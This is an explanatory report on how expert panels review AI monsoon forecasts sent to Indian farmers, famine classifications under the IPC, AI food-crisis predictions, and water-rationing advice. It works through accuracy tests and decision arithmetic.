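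Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to build in more of this from the start. In May 2025 it announced 21 projects under a programme of about £57 million. Five of them could include outdoor experiments on thickening sea ice, brightening clouds and related ideas. ARIA required an environmental assessment and consultation with local people before any outdoor work. A committee chaired by the climate scientist Piers Forster advises on the experiments, while ARIA controls the money and can withhold it. One weakness of this arrangement is that the committee advises an agency that wants the projects to succeed. Parliament has also exempted ARIA from Britain's freedom of information law, so published assessments and committee advice matter more.

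Some critics object to the research itself rather than to its oversight. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann compared Britain's programme to treating cancer with aspirin, because reflecting sunlight leaves the greenhouse gases in the air. Supporters reply that governments may one day consider cooling in desperation, and that ignorance would then be dangerous. A panel could accept this and approve a small experiment while refusing any recommendation to deploy. It should vote on the two questions separately, because approving an experiment with two kilograms of dust does not settle whether anyone may alter the world's rainfall. No national panel has the authority to decide that.

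## Food and water: reviewing forecasts, famine findings and rationing

In much of India, farmers plant when the summer monsoon arrives. Seeds sown after the first showers can die if a dry spell follows, but a farmer who waits too long loses part of the growing season. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when steady rain would reach their area. Nobody could check each forecast before it went out, so experts reviewed the forecasting system and the wording of its messages.

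### Testing a forecast on the date farmers need

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has long predicted when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains start elsewhere. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) chose to forecast local onset, which is more relevant to farmers deciding when to plant. They define it as the start of the first five-day wet spell with at least the usual rainfall for such a spell and no ten-day dry spell in the 30 days that follow. Because of the 30-day condition, nobody can confirm the onset date until a month later.

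In *Decision-oriented benchmarking of AI weather models for subseasonal monsoon onset forecasts*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) first compared monsoon onset forecasts from six existing AI models and one physics-based model with more than a century of rain-gauge records. About 15 days ahead, most of the AI models were more accurate than a forecast based on past onset dates, but at about 30 days they only matched it.

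The dates when rains began in past years are also too easy a benchmark, because farmers can see whether it has rained. In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they still haven't started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42%. Aitken and colleagues built a statistical model that updates the odds in this way, and decided that a forecast should go out only if it beat that model. The AI models, used alone, failed this test for forecasts more than a week ahead.

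The team therefore combined Google's NeuralGCM, the European weather centre's AI model (AIFS) and the rainfall records in three steps.

1. The records give the chance of onset in each of the next four weeks, or later, given that it hasn't happened yet.
2. Each AI model predicts the wettest five days and the driest ten days starting in each week.
3. A formula fitted to past seasons turns these numbers into five probabilities that add up to 100%.

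The formula can weight the AI models more heavily for next week than for four weeks ahead. It also gives less weight to a predicted wet spell at a time of year when early rain has usually failed.

The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if onset happened that week and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 42% scores 0.34 if the rains start that week and 0.18 if they don't.

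| Test of the blended forecast | Compared with | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | The updated odds | About 15% |
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | Past onset dates | About 25% |
| 2000–2024, all four weeks together | Past onset dates | 5–10% |
| 2025, live forecasts | Past onset dates | About 20% |

The figures for 2000–2024 may be somewhat too favorable, because both AI models had trained on weather from many of those years and the team picked the best of several designs. In a separate test on 1965–1978, the gains were smaller, and the blend beat the updated odds only for forecasts up to three weeks ahead.

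The team publicly archived its 2025 forecasts as it made them, so they were a prospective test. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. The blend predicted the dry period. Its accuracy was about the same as in a normal year, and its improvement over forecasts based on past dates was larger mostly because those forecasts did so badly that season.

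One good season is still limited evidence. The team developed the blend for 32 squares of land, each roughly 200 kilometres across, but a stalled monsoon affects many of them at once. If the forecast errors in different squares had a correlation of 0.3, the 32 squares would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, according to the formula used earlier for experts with shared errors.

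### Approving a system instead of each forecast

An expert could have read 32 forecasts a week, but no expert can tell from a single forecast whether a 42% chance of rain should have been 35%. Checking that requires a long series of forecasts, as with the 80% forecast for Hurricane Melissa.

According to a University of Chicago account, the ministry and the researchers selected the forecast together, and the ministry sent it through its own text-message service. IMD collaborated on the project. The account describes no independent panel between the researchers and the ministry, and the team that tested the models also built the blend. The team published its methods and possible biases, which helps, but a panel with no part in the work could have checked the tests before the ministry sent the first message.

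The wording of the forecast messages needed as much care as the forecast. Precision Development, a non-profit that advises small farmers, led the work of designing the messages and testing them with farmers. The team included probabilities because farmers facing the same odds may rightly choose differently. Suppose early planting earns a farmer an extra $60 if the rains hold and loses $140 if they fail. Planting early pays on average only if the chance of steady rain is above 70% (140 ÷ 200). A neighbour with a well might lose only $40 if the rains fail, so for them early planting would pay on average above 40% (40 ÷ 100). If the forecast is 55%, the first farmer should wait and the neighbour should plant early, so a single instruction would be wrong for one of them.

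The messages went to 38,845,214 farmers in five languages, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. They mostly changed when they sowed or how they prepared the land, and some changed crops. These percentages can't reliably be applied to all 38 million farmers, because the other 11 states may differ and many recipients may never have read the message.

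Aitken and colleagues argue that whether farmers change their decisions is a better test of a forecast than the size of the harvest. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed may earn less in a wet year and still have been right to insure against a dry one. But their argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast correctly. A misleading message would also change decisions, so the survey supports the programme only together with the accuracy tests.

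Approving a whole system saves the panel a lot of work, but one error, such as a bad translation, could then mislead millions of people on the same morning. The panel should therefore specify in its approval the model version, the regions, the longest forecast period and the exact wording in each language. Before each release, one person can check in a few minutes that the rainfall data arrived, that the probabilities add up and that the text matches the forecast. The panel should review the forecasts' scores after every season and withdraw its approval if they no longer beat what farmers already know.

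### The dry season of 2026

The government planned to bring the forecasts in-house for 2026 and add models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, according to AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). IMD launched the new system in May. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) and issues probabilistic forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). A minister gave its error margin as around four days, but that margin is hard to use without knowing how often the error is larger. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four days, about a third of the forecasts would miss by more than that.

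The finer map and new models make this a different system, so the 2025 results don't automatically apply to it. The weather also differed. IMD had predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026), but it arrived on 4 June (ICAR-CRIDA, *NAAS Bulletin 31 August 2026*, 2026). By 17 June, national rainfall was nearly 40% below normal (The Straits Times, *India monsoon starts almost 40% short as El Nino curbs rain*, 2026). The season ended 12.6% below normal, with the fourth-lowest total since 2001 (Hindustan Times, *Southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit, fourth-lowest rainfall since 2001*, 2026).

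None of this shows that the AI forecasts failed. The Kerala date is a separate prediction, and onset forecasts don't predict how much rain will fall over the season. A farmer could have planted on the right day and still lost the crop in August. Judging the 2026 system requires comparing its weekly forecasts with rain gauge readings in each block.

No one knows how much the forecasts have helped. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-directs the Chicago initiative, said that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports that AI-based advisories had reached about 52.8 million farmers by August 2026, but that a minister told parliament the government had not specifically assessed AI's effect on farming.

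### How experts confirm a famine

When a harvest fails or a war cuts off supplies, governments and aid agencies need to know how bad the hunger is. Most of them use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-step scale from minimal hunger to famine. An area is in famine when it passes three thresholds.

| What analysts measure | Famine threshold |
|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food |
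| Malnutrition | At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or 15% by arm circumference |
| Deaths | At least 2 people in 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease |

Analysts from the government, UN agencies and aid groups first classify the area together. If they find famine, or can't agree, the case goes to the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists in food security, nutrition and mortality. The committee checks whether the evidence supports the classification, but it has no power to send food or open a road.

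The third threshold, two deaths per 10,000 people per day, is the hardest to establish. In a town of 500,000 people, it means 100 deaths a day. Suppose surveyors ask households with a total of 3,000 members about deaths in the past 90 days. At the threshold, they would expect to hear of 54 (3,000 × 90 × 2 ÷ 10,000). Chance alone could put the estimated rate anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5, and the estimate would be an average over the past three months rather than today's rate. If the committee waited two weeks for a better survey, another 1,400 people would die at the threshold rate.

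When data are missing, the experts may still classify an area as famine "with reasonable evidence" if there is clear evidence that it has passed two thresholds and they can reasonably conclude that it has probably passed the third. The finding can still come late, even with this allowance.

| Place | Evidence | Finding published |
|---|---|---|
| Zamzam camp, Sudan | Screening of children in March and April 2024, among other data | 1 August 2024 |
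| Gaza Governorate | Conditions as of 15 August 2025 | 22 August 2025 |
| El Fasher, Sudan | Conditions in September 2025 | 3 November 2025 |

In Somalia in 2011, roughly half of the estimated 258,000 deaths occurred before famine was declared, so aid agencies shouldn't wait for a declaration before responding.

The committee doesn't always confirm the worst reading. In June 2024 it reviewed an analysis by FEWS NET, an American early-warning service, which had concluded that famine was possibly under way in northern Gaza. The committee did not find the conclusion plausible, partly because the analysis had left out some private food deliveries and supplies to bakeries. Such omissions can greatly change the estimated food supply. If 300,000 people each need 0.6 kilograms of food a day, the area needs 180 tonnes. Recorded aid of 110 tonnes would meet 61% of that need, and another 70 tonnes from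 traders would meet the rest if everyone could afford to buy it.

When the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate in August 2025, its weakest evidence was on deaths. The health system had largely collapsed and many deaths went unrecorded, so the experts inferred that the area had passed the famine threshold for deaths. Israel rejected the finding, objecting to incomplete data and the use of arm measurements. The IPC replied that these measurements were an established part of its method. Sudan's government had gone further in December 2024, suspending its participation in the IPC system the day before the committee reported famine in five areas.

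If reviewers require complete data before they declare a famine, an army can prevent the finding by keeping out the surveyors who would count the deaths. Inferring famine from incomplete data is also risky, because experts under moral pressure may see famine in ambiguous numbers. Publishing the evidence for each famine threshold separately lets other people judge the inference.

Across the whole IPC scale, analysts seem to underestimate hunger more often than they overestimate it. In *Official estimates of global food insecurity undercount acute hunger*, Lentz, Baylis and colleagues (2025) re-examined IPC analyses and estimated that about 293 million people needed urgent help, compared with the official total of about 227 million. Classifications clustered just below the crisis threshold. Analysts working by consensus apparently chose the milder phase when the evidence conflicted.

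### What a famine committee could accept from AI

AI forecasts of food crises can cover places that surveyors rarely visit, but they miss many crises. Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*, trained a model on FEWS NET's past classifications. Three months ahead, it predicted 20% of the 96 crises that began in herding areas, and between 20% and 50% of the 22 in areas that mix herding and crops. Over eight months, it did about as well as FEWS NET's human analysts in those two kinds of area, but clearly worse in crop-farming areas. Newer models may do better.

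Suppose a model with that 20% catch rate watches 1,000 districts, of which 50 will enter a crisis within three months, and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will raise 29 alarms, of which 10 are real, and miss 40 crises. The alarms are still useful to an agency with few survey teams, because a third of the flagged districts are heading for a crisis, compared with a twentieth of all districts. But the 40 missed crises are all among the 971 districts without an alarm, so an official who cut surveys there to save money would be relying on the model where it is weakest.

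A committee could treat an alarm as a reason to send surveyors, or to move food closer while they work. It could also use AI to recalculate the food supply under different assumptions and to search delivery records for the kind of omission that mattered in Gaza. It shouldn't accept a predicted death rate in place of evidence about deaths. Reviewers confirmed famine in only four countries or territories between 2011 and 2025, far too few to show that a model can recognise the next famine.

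A model trained on analysts' past classifications also learns their habits. If the analysts have been undercounting hunger, a model that reproduces their judgments perfectly will undercount it too, so its agreement with them would be circular evidence of its accuracy.

### Who goes short when a reservoir runs low

In this invented example, a reservoir holds 300 units of water at the start of a six-month dry season. The city uses 25 units a month and the farms use 30. Rivers normally bring in 20 a month, but there is a 1-in-10 chance that they bring only 5. An AI system advises cutting the farms' water by a third for the whole season.

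| | Normal inflow | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Starting storage | 300 | 300 |
| Inflow over six months | +120 | +30 |
| City | −150 | −150 |
| Farms at full supply | −180 | −180 |
| **Left with full supply** | **90** | **0** |
| **Left with the farm cut** | **150** | **60** |

Even in the dry case, full supply lasts the six months. The cut protects against late rain. If the reservoir were empty, the city would get only the 5 units a month flowing in, a fifth of its normal water, whereas with 60 units left and the farms shut off, it could keep full supply for three more months.

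Hydrologists can check much of this by measuring whether silt has reduced the 300 units and whether the lowest outlet can reach all of the water. They should also ask about evaporation, which the table omits. If it removes 5 units a month, full supply in the dry case falls 30 units short in the final month.

The 1-in-10 estimate deserves the closest look. If it comes from 4 dry seasons in 40 years of records, the true chance of a dry season could plausibly be between 4% and 23%. If three of those four came in the last 15 years, 20% may be a better estimate.

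To see whether that matters, suppose the cut costs farmers $6 million and an empty reservoir at the end of the dry season would cost the city $40 million on average, allowing for the chance that the rain comes on time.

| Chance of a dry season | Average loss the cut prevents | Cost to farmers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 million | $6 million | −$4 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $6 million | −$2 million |
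| 15% | $6 million | $6 million | 0 |
| 20% | $8 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| 30% | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |

On these figures, the AI's estimate doesn't justify its advice, but an estimate of 20% would. The break-even point is 15% (6 ÷ 40), well within the range consistent with the records. If an empty reservoir would cost the city $80 million, the break-even point falls to 7.5%, and the cut makes sense at a probability of 1 in 10.

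The panel should also look for an option between full supply and an immediate cut. The farms could get all their water for two months, then half their supply for the remaining four if the rivers are bringing only 5 units a month by then. This saves the same 60 units, and in nine years out of ten the farmers lose nothing. A late cut may be worse for crops than an early one, because farmers who know in advance can plant less. Suppose a late cut costs farmers $20 million. At a 10% chance of a dry season, waiting then has an average net benefit of $2 million (0.1 × (40 − 20)), while cutting at once has an average net loss of $2 million. Cutting at once is better only if the chance of a dry season is above 30%. This assumes that two months of river readings reliably show whether the season is dry, which the hydrologists would have to confirm.

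All these sums treat a dollar lost by a farmer like a dollar lost by the city, and hydrologists can't determine whether that is fair. The farmers would bear the loss to protect the city. The same 60 units could come from cutting the city's use by 40%, or from taking 5 units a month each from the farmers and the city. The city could also pay the farmers for the water they give up, which would change who bears the loss but not how much water is left in the reservoir. The panel can report how each option would affect harvests and household water supply, but the deciding body makes the choice.

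Machine learning already helps estimate the inflows that such choices depend on. *Assessing the New Natural Resources Conservation Service Water Supply Forecast Model for the American West* (Fleming, Garen and colleagues, 2021) describes M4, a system that a US government agency built to predict how much water rivers will carry, largely from melting snow. M4 combines several statistical and machine-learning models. The agency tested it on past data at 20 sites, then ran it live at some of them in the 2020 season, when its forecasters also checked whether known processes such as snowmelt could explain the results.

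M4 predicts a volume of water but doesn't control any gates, so a reservoir operator who distrusts the forecast can use the National Weather Service's instead or follow the dam's standing release rules. An operator might do this after learning that a snow gauge has failed, or that a wildfire has changed how a hillside sheds water. Overruling the forecast is harder if a rationing plan uses the forecast automatically, because the operator then needs the authority to freeze the plan at last month's allocations while somebody checks the gauge.
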